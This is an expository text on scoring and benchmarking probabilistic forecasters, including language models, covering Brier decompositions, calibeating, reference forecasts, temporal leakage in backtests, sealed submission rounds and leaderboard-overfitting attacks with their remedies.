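Foster and Hart argue that expertise shows in the *refinement* part of the Brier score, which is uncertainty minus resolution. Refinement is the score a forecaster would get if each forecast were replaced with the observed share for its group, and in the example it is 0.1583. Suppose that rain, once it starts, nearly always lasts exactly two days. A forecaster who has noticed this can separate the days after a first wet day, when rain has a 90% chance, from the days after a second wet day, when it has a 10% chance. The average squared error in each group is then only 0.09. An ignorant forecaster can guarantee good calibration by the methods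 described earlier, but it can't create groups like these without knowing something about the weather.

Meteorologists Zhu and Ebert similarly note that statistical correction can always improve reliability in principle, but not resolution. The distinction can change how we read a ranking. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, compared four systems on 76 questions from a tournament run by the research agency of the US intelligence services. The system with the highest resolution came last on the Brier score because it was badly calibrated. Perfect recalibration would have put it ahead of the winner by about 0.01 on a scale that runs to 2. That lead is unconvincing because changing the width of the groups used to sort forecasts shifted the estimated score components by about 0.02.

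Correcting the numbers afterwards is easy, because the evaluator knows how often the events in each group happened. Foster and Hart show that a forecaster can do nearly as well while the events are still arriving. They call this *calibeating*, meaning beating another forecaster by the amount of its calibration error. The simplest version has three steps:

1. Wait for the other forecaster's forecast.
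2. Find the earlier events to which that forecaster gave the same number.
3. Announce the share of those events that happened. If there are none, announce any number.

Suppose the original forecaster gives 90% to half of all events and 10% to the other half, but the true chances are 70% and 30%. Its forecasts separate likelier events from less likely ones but are overconfident, and its Brier score averages 0.25, the same as forecasting 50% every time. The calibeating forecaster soon gives about 70% when the original gives 90%, and about 30% when the original gives 10%. Over 1,000 events, its score averages about 0.213, close to the 0.21 expected from forecasting the true chances.

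The guarantee holds for any sequence of outcomes. If the original forecaster uses K different numbers over N events, the calibeating forecaster's Brier score exceeds the original's refinement score by at most K(ln N + 1)/N, or 0.016 in this example. The bound follows because using a group's share so far, instead of its final share, adds at most 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n to the total squared error in a group of n events, and this sum grows only logarithmically. The bound is useful only when K is much smaller than N, because the method learns from repeated uses of the same forecast.

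In *Calibeating Made Simple*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) explain why such a simple method works. Within each group, the task is to do almost as well as the best fixed forecast in hindsight, which standard learning algorithms can do. An adaptive system can therefore run a separate copy of such an algorithm for each number the original forecaster uses. They also find that, with several original forecasters at once, the extra loss from adding forecasters grows only with the logarithm of their number.

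Combining forecasters can give better predictions than the best one alone. Suppose that two forecasters each say either 40% or 60%, and that an event happens exactly when they agree. Whichever number a forecaster gives, the event happens half the time, so neither is useful alone, and a weighted average doesn't help. But a system that keeps a separate record for each pair of forecasts soon predicts every event correctly. Foster and Hart note that this version of calibeating is therefore stronger than the usual goal of matching the best expert or the best weighted average.

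The improvement may not carry over to another score. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) shows that every proper score can be split into calibration and refinement, and that a forecaster whose calibration error vanishes under the Brier score is also calibrated under every other bounded proper score. However, it also gives an example in which one forecaster calibeats another under the Brier score but not under a different proper score. Grouping records by each pair of original and corrected forecasts solves this problem.

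An adaptive system that receives another forecaster's forecasts can get a good Brier score by correcting them. The corrected forecasts are honest, since they are the best estimates the system can make, and they may be useful. But the other forecaster did all the work of sorting the events by likelihood. The method works equally well if the forecasts are replaced with other labels. If someone marks each event "sport" or "weather", the system learns one rate for each label. If every event has the same label, the system forecasts the share of all earlier events that happened.

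### Skill scores and their references

A *skill score* expresses a forecaster's improvement over a reference as a share of the reference's Brier score:

Skill score = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score ÷ reference's Brier score)

A perfect forecaster scores 1 and the reference scores 0. In the 20-event example, the sorting forecaster's skill score against the constant is 1 − 0.16/0.24, or one third.

The reference matters most when nearly all events have the same outcome. *Identifiability of Neologism Dynamics from Aggregate Corpus Counts* (2026) reports a Brier score of 0.067 for forecasts of whether a new word would appear in an online community's records. The score is this low largely because the word appeared in 90.2% of cases. A constant forecast of 90.2% would have scored 0.088, which gives a skill score of 0.24.

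Evaluators often use the overall share of events that happened as the constant. Jolliffe and Stephenson point out in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable* that dividing by a reference calculated from the same outcomes makes the skill score improper, except in very large samples. An adaptive forecaster can exploit this. Suppose that one of the first nine events happened and the tenth has a 50% chance. If the tenth happens, the overall share will be 20% and the reference's Brier score 0.16. If it doesn't, the share will be 10% and the reference's score 0.09. Dividing by the smaller score makes the forecaster's squared errors count for more if the event doesn't happen, so the forecaster gets its best expected skill score by announcing 36% instead of 50%.

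After 99 events, ten of which happened, the best announcement is 48%, so the distortion shrinks as the record grows. An evaluator can remove it by taking the base rate from earlier data or by reporting the difference between the two Brier scores instead of the ratio. The forecaster's choices don't affect the reference's score, so subtracting it leaves the incentive to be honest unchanged.

### When the event rate changes

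A constant reference has a more serious problem if the event rate changes. Suppose each of the 500 events in the first half of a period has a 20% chance of happening, and each of the 500 in the second half has a 60% chance. The table shows what several simple forecasters would score on average.

| Forecast | Brier score, first half | Brier score, second half | Overall | Skill score against constant 40% |
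|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 40% | 0.200 | 0.280 | 0.240 | 0 |
| Share of all events so far | 0.162 | 0.320 | 0.241 | −0.01 |
| Share of the latest 50 events | 0.163 | 0.250 | 0.207 | 0.14 |
| Exact current rate | 0.160 | 0.240 | 0.200 | 0.17 |

The forecaster in the last row gives the same probability to every event on the same day, so it can't tell them apart, but it still gets a skill score of 0.17. The Murphy split doesn't correct for this, because it gives the forecaster a resolution of 0.04 for separating the first half of the period from the second. The forecaster in the third row gets most of the same credit by keeping a list of recent results (including 50 from before the start), without using any information about why the rate changed.

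The share of all events so far is little better than the constant as a reference, because it adjusts too slowly. The skill score of the forecaster that knows the exact rate falls from 0.17 to 0.03 when the reference is the share of the latest 50 events. An evaluator who doesn't know how quickly the rate will change can calculate several such references and require forecasters to beat all of them. This follows Jolliffe and Stephenson's advice to credit a forecaster with skill only if it beats the best score any unskilled forecast could get.

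This problem occurs in climate forecasting. Barnston and colleagues (2010) found higher skill for seasonal temperature forecasts than for rainfall forecasts, partly because the forecasters correctly raised the chance of above-normal temperatures as the climate warmed. Siegert examined forecasts of average European summer temperatures from 1983 to 2009, when there was a clear warming trend. On a score for continuous quantities, measured in degrees, the resolution was 0.079 against the historical distribution, but only 0.043 when the reference also used the previous summer's temperature. Nearly half of the apparent value was therefore information already available in the previous year's records.

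### When categories have different base rates

Mixing places or subjects has the same effect as mixing periods. In *Measuring forecast skill*, Hamill and Juras (2006) imagine two islands where the forecaster knows how often each temperature occurs but cannot predict the weather on any given day. The temperature might be above zero on 84% of days on one island and 16% on the other. Forecasting those two rates gives a Brier score of 0.13. A reference that always forecasts the overall rate of 50% scores 0.25, so the forecaster's skill score is 0.47. The skill score rises as the two climates differ more, even though the forecaster still cannot predict the weather on either island.

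Hamill and Juras's real example uses 25 winters of yes-or-no forecasts of at least 5 millimetres of rain across the United States. They used the equitable threat score, which counts correct "yes" forecasts after allowing for lucky guesses. The score was 0.415 when they pooled all locations, but about 0.28 when they divided the locations into six groups by how often it rained and averaged the groups' scores.

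An evaluator can make the same correction to a Brier skill score in two ways. Comparing the forecasts with a separate base rate for each group removes the false credit, but groups with more uncertain outcomes still count for more. Averaging the groups' own skill scores gives every event equal weight, but a small group with an unusual result can distort the average. The base rate is also hard to estimate for a small group. Calculating it from the same few outcomes fits the reference to them too closely and understates the forecaster's skill, so it is better to use earlier results from the same group.

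### A base-rate comparison on market questions

The Polymarket study by Li and colleagues shows how much these choices affect the reading of a modest result. They drew 3,000 questions in nine categories from more than 600,000 resolved markets. The models saw only the question, without search results or the market price. The reference was a constant forecast equal to the share of "yes" outcomes in the same period. The table gives the results for about 1,500 questions that resolved on or after 30 June 2025.

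| Model | Brier score | Improvement on the constant |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.183 | 0.033 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.186 | 0.030 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.189 | 0.028 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.192 | 0.024 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.210 | 0.006 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.234 | −0.018 |

The Claude models' skill scores are between 0.11 and 0.15, and their improvements are too large to be due to chance. The larger Qwen model can't be distinguished from the constant, and the smaller one is significantly worse. For Opus, the Murphy split gives a reliability error of 0.012, a resolution of 0.034 and an uncertainty of 0.215, so recalibration could have improved the score by about 0.012.

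Leakage may have helped some of the models. Li and colleagues set the boundary date after the earliest Claude cutoff, and about 40% of the later questions that Sonnet 4.6 answered had resolved before that model's own cutoff. But Opus 4.1, whose training data ended in March 2025, improved on the constant the most, so leakage is unlikely to be the main explanation.

It is harder to rule out the earlier possibility that the models had learned only how often each kind of question resolves "yes". Forecasting the right rate for each category improves on the constant forecast by the variance of those rates. To produce an improvement of 0.024 to 0.033, the rates would typically have to differ from the overall rate by 15 to 18 percentage points. About half of the later questions fell into a general "other" category, which makes such a large spread across the nine categories less likely. But the rates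 for narrower types of question, such as whether a price will reach a record high this week, can easily differ by that much.

The size of the improvement also depends on how the questions are worded. Merkle and Hartman explain that a pooled base rate has little meaning when the questions cover different subjects, because "yes" may stand for war in one question and peace in another. In the Polymarket sample, "no" was the more common outcome, which is why the constant scored 0.216. If someone reversed the wording of a random half of the questions, about 50% of the outcomes would be "yes" and the constant would score 0.25. A model that answered consistently would keep its Brier score, so the improvement for Sonnet 4.5 would grow from 0.030 to about 0.064. A reference that predicts no change avoids this problem on questions about whether something will change.

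The results don't show what current systems with tools can do. Li and colleagues note that the results don't show how much better a forecaster could have done either, because the study has no comparison with market prices or expert forecasters.

### Putting public forecasts into the reference

A reference should use what was public when the forecaster answered, including recent event rates, the type of question and any published forecasts. The evaluator should write down the rule for calculating the reference in advance and apply it when the forecasts are due. If a market is trading on the same question, its price is an obvious choice, and ForecastBench uses market prices, as a later section describes. But the raw price may be too weak a reference, because if the market is systematically overconfident, a system can beat it just by correcting for that overconfidence, as in calibeating.

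Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, allow for this. They collected 4,974 resolved questions that already had a forecast from a market, a crowd or a statistical model. They recalibrated those external forecasts using only results available at the time, and used the recalibrated versions as the reference. Four older open-weight language models answered the same questions without searching or seeing the external forecast. The reference scored 0.0757, and the best model alone scored 0.0946, 25% worse. But a combination of the models and the external forecasts scored 0.0732, 3.35% better than the reference.

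A worse forecaster can improve a better one if it tends to disagree in the right direction. Let d be the model's forecast minus the external forecast, and e the external forecast minus the outcome. Moving the external forecast a fraction λ of the way towards the model changes the Brier score by

2λ × average(d × e) + λ² × average(d²)

The best fraction is −average(d × e) ÷ average(d²). Suppose a market gives every event a 60% chance, when half of them have a 55% chance and the other half have a 65% chance. The model gives 50% for the first kind and 80% for the second. Its expected Brier score is worse than the market's by 0.01, because it exaggerates the difference between the two kinds. But the best fraction here is 30%, and moving the market's forecasts that far towards the model's gives 57% and 66%, which removes nine tenths of the market's avoidable error.

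Tiwari and colleagues estimated these fractions from past results, so their combined system is adaptive. Its advantage over the recalibrated reference is evidence that the models added information about individual questions, or at least about types of question that the external forecasters had misjudged. The improvement was larger where fewer people had traded or forecast. On Polymarket it was 0.0004, which could have been due to chance. The overall improvement was similar, at 0.0023, on a separate set of 1,173 later questions, but that set was too small to rule out no improvement. The models also answered after the events, so information about the outcomes may have leaked into their answers.

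In another comparison, showing the models the external forecast before they answered cut the benefit of combining their forecasts with it by about half, from 0.0015 to 0.0007. An evaluator who wants to know what a system can add to a market price should therefore collect its forecasts before the system sees the price.

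## Fixing when forecasts are made and what is known by then

A reference forecast is a fair comparison only if it uses the same information as the forecaster, and that information changes from day to day. This matters most for questions about a running count, such as the number of security incidents in a month. By the last week, most of the count is public, and a forecaster that adds up the incidents so far will come close to the total. The late forecast is the forecaster's honest best estimate, so it isn't steering and the Brier score does nothing to prevent it.

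Suppose incidents occur independently at an average rate of two a day, so a 30-day month has 60 on average. The forecaster knows only this rate and the count so far. Each morning it forecasts the month's total by adding two to the count for every day still to come. The variance of a count of independent incidents equals its expected value, so on the first morning the error has a standard deviation of √60, or about 7.7. The table also shows how well the same rule predicts whether the month will have more than 60 incidents.

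| Days already counted | Incidents still expected | Standard deviation of the error in the total | Expected Brier score on "more than 60?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 7.7 | 0.25 |
| 15 | 30 | 5.5 | 0.17 |
| 27 | 6 | 2.4 | 0.07 |
| 29 | 2 | 1.4 | 0.04 |

If an evaluator pools the forecasts from all 30 mornings, the counting rule's average squared error is 31. A constant forecast of 60 has an average squared error of 60, so the counting rule gets a skill score of 0.48 through arithmetic alone. An analyst who understands the causes of the incidents might halve the expected squared error on the first morning. Her error would still have a standard deviation of 5.5, more than twice that of the counting rule after 27 days. A ranking that ignores forecast dates would therefore place her below the counting rule, even though only she knows anything about future incidents.

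The remedy is to base the reference forecast on the same count. If the reference is "count so far plus two a day", the counting rule has a skill score of zero every morning of the month, and the analyst has 0.5 on the first morning.

### Scores averaged over time

Many forecasting tournaments let people revise their forecasts until a question closes. The organisers carry each forecast forward until its author changes it, score it every day, and average the daily scores. The average depends heavily on how they treat the days before a forecaster's first forecast.

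Schuler, Murmann and colleagues (2025), in *Individual foresight*, compare several rules for scoring people who start forecasting on different days. The simplest averages only the days on which a person had a forecast in place. The *mean daily Brier score* fills each day before a person's first forecast with the average score of the people who had already answered. A third rule fills those days with the score for a 50% forecast. They prefer a fourth, which also fills with 50% but gives later days more weight, so that day 20 counts twice as much as day 10.

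The next table applies these rules to two forecasters who use the counting rule on "more than 60?" and update every morning. One starts on the first morning and the other waits until 27 days have passed. In the second row, everyone else in the crowd uses the counting rule too.

| Treatment of missed days | Starts on day 1 | Starts after 27 days |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| Fill with the crowd's score | 0.16 | 0.16 |
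| Fill with the score for 50% | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Fill with the score for 50%, and weight later days more | 0.13 | 0.21 |

Leaving out the missed days greatly favors the latecomer. Filling them with the crowd's score removes the advantage in this example, but Schuler and colleagues point out that forecasters still benefit from waiting until they think they know more than the average participant. A weak forecaster can receive the crowd's score for weeks and then answer once the question has become easy.

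Frequent updating has a similar effect. Someone who uses the counting rule only on the first morning will average 0.25 on this question. Revising once halfway through lowers the average to 0.21, and revising daily lowers it to 0.16. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) found in *Small steps to accuracy* that the most accurate people in a four-year geopolitical tournament made frequent, small revisions. This pattern may well reflect better judgement, but a time-averaged score also rewards diligence directly, so the correlation alone can't show how much of their advantage is foresight.

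The choice of rule for handling missed days can change a study's conclusions. Schuler and colleagues rescored the forecasts of 9,694 people on 498 questions from a tournament held between 2011 and 2015. The three rules that fill in missed days agreed closely with one another, and much less closely with the rule that omits them. Training in probability and working in teams appeared to improve forecasts under the rule that omits missed days, but had no clear effect under the other three.

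The case for giving later days more weight is that questions get easier over time, so a person who is right early and wrong late was probably lucky. In simulations, the weighted scores tracked true ability more consistently than the alternatives. But the simulations assumed that better forecasters also tended to answer sooner, and the advantage disappeared when Schuler and colleagues removed the links between ability and behaviour. An AI system answers when someone runs it, so its promptness is poor evidence of its ability. The weighting also gives the most weight to the days when a running count already reveals most of the answer.

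A question that can resolve early causes a subtler problem. Suppose an event has a 20% chance of happening in the first half of the year and, failing that, a 25% chance in the second half. The honest forecast in January is 40%. If the organiser averages only over the time the question was open, the January forecast makes up the whole score when the event happens early and half of the score otherwise. The best January forecast is then 50%, because the early "yes" counts double. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* suggests averaging over the full scheduled period and counting the days after an early resolution as zero. The weight of each day then no longer depends on the outcome, so 40% is again the best forecast.

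All these adjustments are needed because people can't all answer at once. Metaculus accepts that scoring a single forecast works well when everyone predicts simultaneously. AI systems can do this, so a benchmark can avoid most of these adjustments by collecting forecasts on common dates, say 30 days, seven days and one day before each question is due. It should report a separate score for each date and compare it with the score of a reference forecast from the same time. If a system misses a date, the organiser can fill the gap with a 50% forecast or another weak default fixed in advance.

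There is a good argument for also keeping a time-averaged score, because it rewards keeping a forecast current, which benefits someone who consults it on a random day. But such a score measures a forecasting service, including how often its operators run it, and should be labeled that way.

### A reference that improves faster than the model

Lee, Mostafa and Shastri (2026) show in *TimeSeek* how much the forecast date can matter. They asked ten language models to forecast 150 questions from Kalshi, a regulated American prediction market, at five points in each market's life, from just after it opened to just before it closed. At each point, each model answered once with web search and once without, for 15,000 forecasts in all. The models didn't see the market price, and their forecasts were compared with the price at the same moment.

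Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, did best overall.

| Point in the market's life | Skill score with search | Claude's Brier score ÷ the market's | Skill score without search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just after opening | +0.167 | 0.83 | −0.022 |
| 25% | +0.059 | 0.94 | −0.319 |
| 50% | −0.136 | 1.14 | −0.676 |
| 75% | −0.165 | 1.17 | −0.981 |
| Just before close | −0.829 | 1.83 | −2.212 |

Four of the ten models beat the market just after opening, and all ten were far behind it just before close. A skill score is a ratio, and here the market's score improved much faster than Claude's, so the drop does not mean that the models got worse at forecasting. For example, suppose the market's Brier score fell from 0.18 to 0.03 while the model's fell from 0.15 to 0.055. These invented figures give the same two skill scores, although the model removed nearly two thirds of its error. The model's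 lead at the start would be 0.03 and its deficit at the end only 0.025, which is another reason to report the difference between Brier scores along with the ratio.

Lee and colleagues suggest that early prices reflect few trades, so a model that searches the web can find public information that traders have not yet used. Later, traders react to news continuously, and a model that searches only occasionally falls behind. The last column fits this explanation. Near the close, a model without search doesn't have the running count, and its errors are more than three times the market's.

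Claude's pooled skill score of −0.068 obscures both its early advantage and its late deficit. Early forecasts also influence the pooled score more, because errors are larger when less is known. A simple average of the five skill scores is −0.18.

The figures need some caution. They are point estimates from 150 markets, without confidence intervals. The five points are fractions of a market's life, and the markets lasted from 2 to 337 days. At the halfway point, one question had a day left and another had more than five months, so a breakdown by days remaining would be more useful for planning an evaluation. Lee and colleagues also used a date filter to keep later pages out of the search results, and such filters often fail.

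### Questions that give away their answers

Testing a forecaster on past events requires recreating what was known on an earlier date. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in their survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, define an admissible forecast as one that depends only on information available before the decision. Later information can enter through the documents a system retrieves, its training data, or the choice of questions.

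A forecaster could infer the answer to the earlier question about Queen Elizabeth's hundredth birthday because only a "no" could be known by 2025. Paleka and colleagues found the same flaw in published benchmarks. In one set of questions that resolved by January 2024, at least 3.8% had resolved ahead of schedule, including one about whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. In another set, at least 10% had.

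Questions that researchers write from old news articles can give away their answers, because newspapers report what happened and rarely mention what didn't. One question in such a dataset was whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of Omira Street in Detroit in early November 2024, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. Paleka and colleagues judged that over 90% of the dataset was similarly overspecific. Even weak classifiers could use such clues to answer more than 80% of its yes-or-no questions correctly.

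An evaluator can correct for early resolution by including a past question only if any of its possible answers could have been confirmed by now. This means selecting questions by due date, not by whether they have resolved. Live benchmarks need the same rule. Suppose that 100 questions each have a 10% chance of a "yes" by the end of the year. By the end of June, about five will have resolved, all of them "yes". If the organiser scores only those questions, an honest forecaster who says 10% will get a Brier score of 0.81, while one who always says 100% will get a perfect 0.

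### Search results from the future

El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, measured how often search engines' date filters let through later information. For each of 393 resolved Metaculus questions, they set Google's filter to the question's opening date and collected about 100 pages. They repeated this with DuckDuckGo. A language model then graded each page for information from after the opening date.

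| At least one page contained | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Strong evidence about the outcome | 71% of questions | 81% of questions |
| The answer itself | 41% of questions | 55% of questions |

Later information leaked in four ways. Sites update old pages, so a missile database first published in 2017 listed launches up to 2023. A 2016 article about North Korea had a sidebar link to news of a launch in December 2023. Some pages give the wrong date, including one "last updated" in 2020 that mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023. Omissions are the hardest to filter. A reader can infer that there was no war between the United States and Iran by 2024 from a timeline of their relations that runs to 2025 without mentioning one.

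To measure how this affects scores, El Lahib and colleagues gave a model different sets of pages for 93 questions where at least one page revealed the answer. With clean pages only, its Brier score was 0.242, about the same as with no pages. With the pages that contained strong evidence or the answer, its score was 0.108. These were the worst-affected questions, so the average effect across a backtest would be smaller. If 41% of questions improved by that much and the rest not at all, the overall score would still improve by about 0.055. By comparison, the Claude models' entire advantage over a constant forecast in the Polymarket study described earlier was between 0.024 and 0.033.

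The same model graded the pages and made the forecasts, so it may have misread some pages in the same way both times. Its grades matched those of human reviewers exactly in 76% of a sample, and most disagreements were by one grade.

A second filter that reads the pages helps but still misses some leaks. *OracleProto* (2026) reports an audit of 10,000 search results that had already passed such a filter. A language model found 137, or 1.37%, that still stated later facts, and human reviewers confirmed all of them. A system may read dozens of results for each question, and if leaks were spread evenly, one that read 50 would have about an even chance of seeing at least one leak. Leaks probably cluster on certain questions, which would lower the share of questions affected, so an audit should report that share as well as the share of pages. Paleka and colleagues also point out that discarding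 updated pages removes any misleading evidence they contained before the update. The remaining evidence is then more reliable than what a forecaster would have found at the time.

A frozen archive solves more of this problem. *HINDCAST* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) stores about 18 million Reddit posts and comments in their original form, and its system retrieves only those written before a date set separately for each market. It compares each forecast with the market price on that date. Retrieval improved the Brier scores of eight of nine open-weight models, and the largest improvement was from 0.234 to 0.179.

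However, the outcomes influenced the choice of markets. An automated check scored how strongly earlier posts supported the answer that turned out to be right, and Ye and colleagues kept only markets with strong evidence. A system that reads the archive will do well on questions chosen this way. They also balanced the "yes" and "no" outcomes, although 83% of the original markets had resolved "no". A forecaster who reasonably expected most Polymarket questions to resolve "no" would therefore look too pessimistic. Both choices make the scores a poor guide to how the model would do on future questions, even though neither gives it information from after the forecast date.

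### Measuring what a model remembers

Leakage through training data is harder to detect because nobody can inspect what a model has memorised. Zhang and Stadie found that comparing scores before and after the training cutoff can't separate the effect of leakage from that of recent knowledge. Suppose a model's Brier score is 0.15 on questions from before its cutoff and 0.20 on later ones. Without leakage, the earlier score might still have been 0.15, with recent knowledge explaining the whole gap. It might also have been 0.20 or 0.25, with memorised answers lowering it to 0.15. All three possibilities produce the same forecasts and outcomes, so adding more questions doesn't help. Equal scores before and after the cutoff don't prove that a backtest is free of leakage either.

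Even a weak memory of outcomes can improve a forecaster's score substantially. If leakage moves a forecast a fraction w of the way to the outcome, the penalty falls to (1 − w)² of the original. Moving the forecast halfway therefore removes 75% of the penalty, as in the earlier example, and moving it three tenths of the way removes 51%. The benefit is greatest on questions where a forecast without leakage would have been badly wrong, so remembering a few surprising outcomes can improve a score more than remembering many routine ones.

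To correct a score, an auditor needs information from outside the backtest. Zhang and Stadie describe two sources:

- A known training cutoff. Legitimate knowledge should fade gradually around that date, while memories of outcomes stop there. A sudden worsening of the score at the cutoff therefore indicates leakage, although it measures only the leakage near that date.
- A comparable model that can't have seen any of the answers. If the audited model's Brier score worsens by 0.05 from the earlier questions to the later ones, and the clean model's worsens by 0.03, the estimated leakage is 0.02. The auditor adds 0.02 to the audited model's score on the earlier questions.

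The clean model must gain as much from recent knowledge as the audited one would without leakage. When Zhang and Stadie used the much weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo for comparison, the estimated leakage rose to 0.055, but with a better-matched model they found no significant leakage. They also reworded the questions, which can reveal some leakage but not how much to subtract.

The methods were tested on deliberately planted leakage. Two copies of a model were trained on the same news-style documents, except that only one copy's documents stated the outcomes. One such document per question improved the Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 per question improved it by 0.063. The cutoff method detected the leakage at the right date but estimated it at 0.052, when the true average was 0.024. On commercial models, it found a clear jump of 0.078 for GPT-5.5 at its December 2025 cutoff and nothing significant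 for several others. But it could have missed leakage of 0.05 or more in those other models, which is larger than many of the differences that benchmarks report. This kind of correction is too imprecise to compare two systems with close scores, so the evaluator needs questions about the future.

### How to seal a block

Live questions remove most of these leaks if the organiser can show that every forecast came before the outcomes. In a sealed block, all entrants answer the same questions by the same deadline, and nobody can change an answer afterwards. A trusted organiser can seal a block by storing each forecast with its arrival time.

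Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, describe a system that doesn't require that trust. It uses a *hash*, a short code that anyone can calculate from a text but that nobody can feasibly turn back into the text or match with a different one. A round on questions from Polymarket works like this:

1. Before the deadline, each entrant combines its forecasts with the round's number and a long random secret, calculates the hash, and submits only the hash to a public blockchain.
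2. At the deadline, the system stores the market price of each question as the reference.
3. After the deadline, each entrant publishes its forecasts and its secret.
4. The system recalculates the hash and accepts the forecasts only if it matches.
5. When the markets resolve, the system computes each entrant's Brier score and subtracts it from the market's.

The secret keeps rivals from working out a forecast from its hash. The system accepts probabilities in steps of a hundredth of a percentage point, so a single question has only 10,001 possible answers. Without the secret, a rival could hash each one and see which matched. An evaluator who doesn't want to use a blockchain can have entrants send the same kind of hash to a newspaper, a public archive or one another.

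A hash proves that a forecast existed by the deadline, but not that it was based on the same information as competing forecasts. In *Foresight Arena*, the standard AI agent makes its forecasts in the last ten minutes before the deadline, so the stored price is at most slightly newer than the forecast. If an entrant commits two days early, its forecast is compared with a price that reflects two more days of news. The organiser should therefore keep the answering window short, or record when each system ran and compare its forecast with the price at that time.

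Commitments also leave entrants some choices after the deadline. If an outcome becomes public before the reveal period ends, an entrant with bad forecasts may choose not to reveal them. The rules should give unrevealed forecasts the worst possible score, since giving them the market's score would reward withholding them. In an open contest, one team can enter under many names with different forecasts and later advertise the best. Requiring teams to register and name their main entry in advance prevents this. The system in *Foresight Arena* leaves unresolved markets out of the score, so its organisers need to wait until every question is due before scoring.

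Even when each round is sealed, entrants see results between rounds and can use them to steer their aggregate score, as described earlier. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov plan rounds of about seven questions and calculate that detecting an advantage of 0.02 over the market takes about 350 forecasts, or 50 rounds. They illustrate the analysis with simulated entrants and don't yet report measurements of real ones. An evaluator who wants to rule out steering between rounds has to pose all 350 questions at once.

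### Scoring updates separately

People who rely on forecasts for months need to know whether a system's forecasts change in response to important news, and by how much. A single sealed forecast can't show this because it covers only one day. The evaluator can test it by setting a second sealed deadline for the same questions, perhaps two weeks after the first. If an event resolves between the deadlines, it should stay in the second score with a penalty of zero for every entrant and for the reference, for the same reason that Metaculus counts the days after an early resolution.

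Comparing the two sets of forecasts provides a check on the size of the revisions. If the second forecasts are well calibrated given everything the system knew, the average squared revision should equal the improvement in the Brier score. Suppose a system first gives every event a 50% chance, then reads the news and moves half of its forecasts to 80% and half to 20%. The average squared revision is 0.3², or 0.09. The table shows three cases, starting from a Brier score of 0.25.

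| Revised forecasts | Share that happened | Average squared revision | Improvement in Brier score | Reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 20% | 80% and 20% | 0.09 | 0.09 | About right |
| 80% and 20% | 70% and 30% | 0.09 | 0.03 | Too strong |
| 60% and 40% | 70% and 30% | 0.01 | 0.03 | Too weak |

Another check, which doesn't require outcomes, is whether a forecaster's revisions are predictable. A forecaster that uses evidence properly can't predict the direction of its next revision, because it would already have made the change. If a system usually raises its 70% forecasts and lowers its 30% forecasts after further reasoning, it is reinforcing its initial view regardless of the evidence. *Martingale Score* (2025) turns this principle into a measure and applies it to language models on questions from Metaculus and Polymarket. The measure isn't sufficient by itself, because a system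 that never revises its forecasts gets a perfect score.

Language models also give different answers to the same prompt, which can look like updating. The evaluator should rerun the system at the second deadline with only the information it had at the first. If its forecasts change as much as they did with two weeks of news, the revisions are mostly noise. For questions about a running count, the second reference should include the newly published figures, so a system gets no credit for adding them up.

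## Limiting what published scores reveal

A sealed deadline controls what a forecaster can know when it answers, but organisers release information about the outcomes each time they publish a score. Suppose an entrant forecasts 45%, 40% and 30% for three events whose outcomes only the organiser knows. If none of them happens, the squared penalties add up to 0.4525. The total rises by 0.1 if the first event happens, by 0.2 if the second does and by 0.4 if the third does. If the organiser reports an average Brier score of 0.3175, the total is 0.9525, which is 0.5 more than if none had happened, so the entrant can work out that the first and third events happened and the second didn't.

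*Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard* (2017) describes an attack that recovers hidden answers from logarithmic scores. The attack earned a perfect score and fourth place out of 848 in the first stage of a contest on cancer screening. Rounding scores limits how many outcomes an entrant can work out from a single score, but they can also learn from many rounded scores.

### Climbing a leaderboard with random answers

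In contests on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, teams submit answers to a fixed set of questions again and again and see a score each time. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, show how an entrant who knows nothing about the questions can climb such a leaderboard. If the answers are all yes or no, the method is:

1. Submit many lists of random answers.
2. Keep the lists that score 50% or better.
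3. For each question, give the answer that most of the kept lists give.

Suppose 4,000 questions count towards the public score, as in Blum and Hardt's simulation. The kept lists beat 50% by only about 0.6 percentage points on average, but a majority vote adds up their small advantages. With 1,000 random lists, the combined list gets about 61% of the answers right, compared with about 53% for the best single list.

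With k lists and n questions, the gain over 50% is proportional to √(k/n), so submitting four times as many lists roughly doubles it. On the simulation's other 8,000 questions, which didn't count towards the public score, the combined list stayed at about 50%. Rounding scores to five decimal places, as Kaggle did, makes no difference, because the attack works as long as the rounding error is below about 1/√n, which is 0.016 for 4,000 questions.

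### Publishing only clear improvements

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, works as follows:

1. The organiser chooses a margin, such as one percentage point, and keeps a record of each team's best published score.
2. When a new submission arrives, the organiser scores it privately.
3. If it beats the team's best published score by more than the margin, the organiser publishes the new score, rounded to a multiple of the margin.
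4. Otherwise, the organiser shows the old best score again.

With a margin of one point, a team whose published score is 62% stays at 62% if its next submission scores 62.6%, but moves to 63% if it scores 63.4%. The team learns only which submissions set a record and roughly what they scored. It can set at most about 100 records, however many lists it submits, and each record makes the next one harder to reach by luck. In the random-list attack, the inflation therefore grows with √(log k/n) instead of √(k/n).

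The organiser can also calculate the margin from the data, by taking the standard deviation of the question-by-question differences in penalty between the new submission and the previous best, and dividing it by √n. If two forecasters' penalties typically differ by 0.1 on each of 500 events, the margin is about 0.0045. Blum and Hardt tried this version on 1,785 submissions to a Kaggle contest, and the rankings hardly changed. That contest had shown little inflation to begin with, so the result shows only that the Ladder does little harm.

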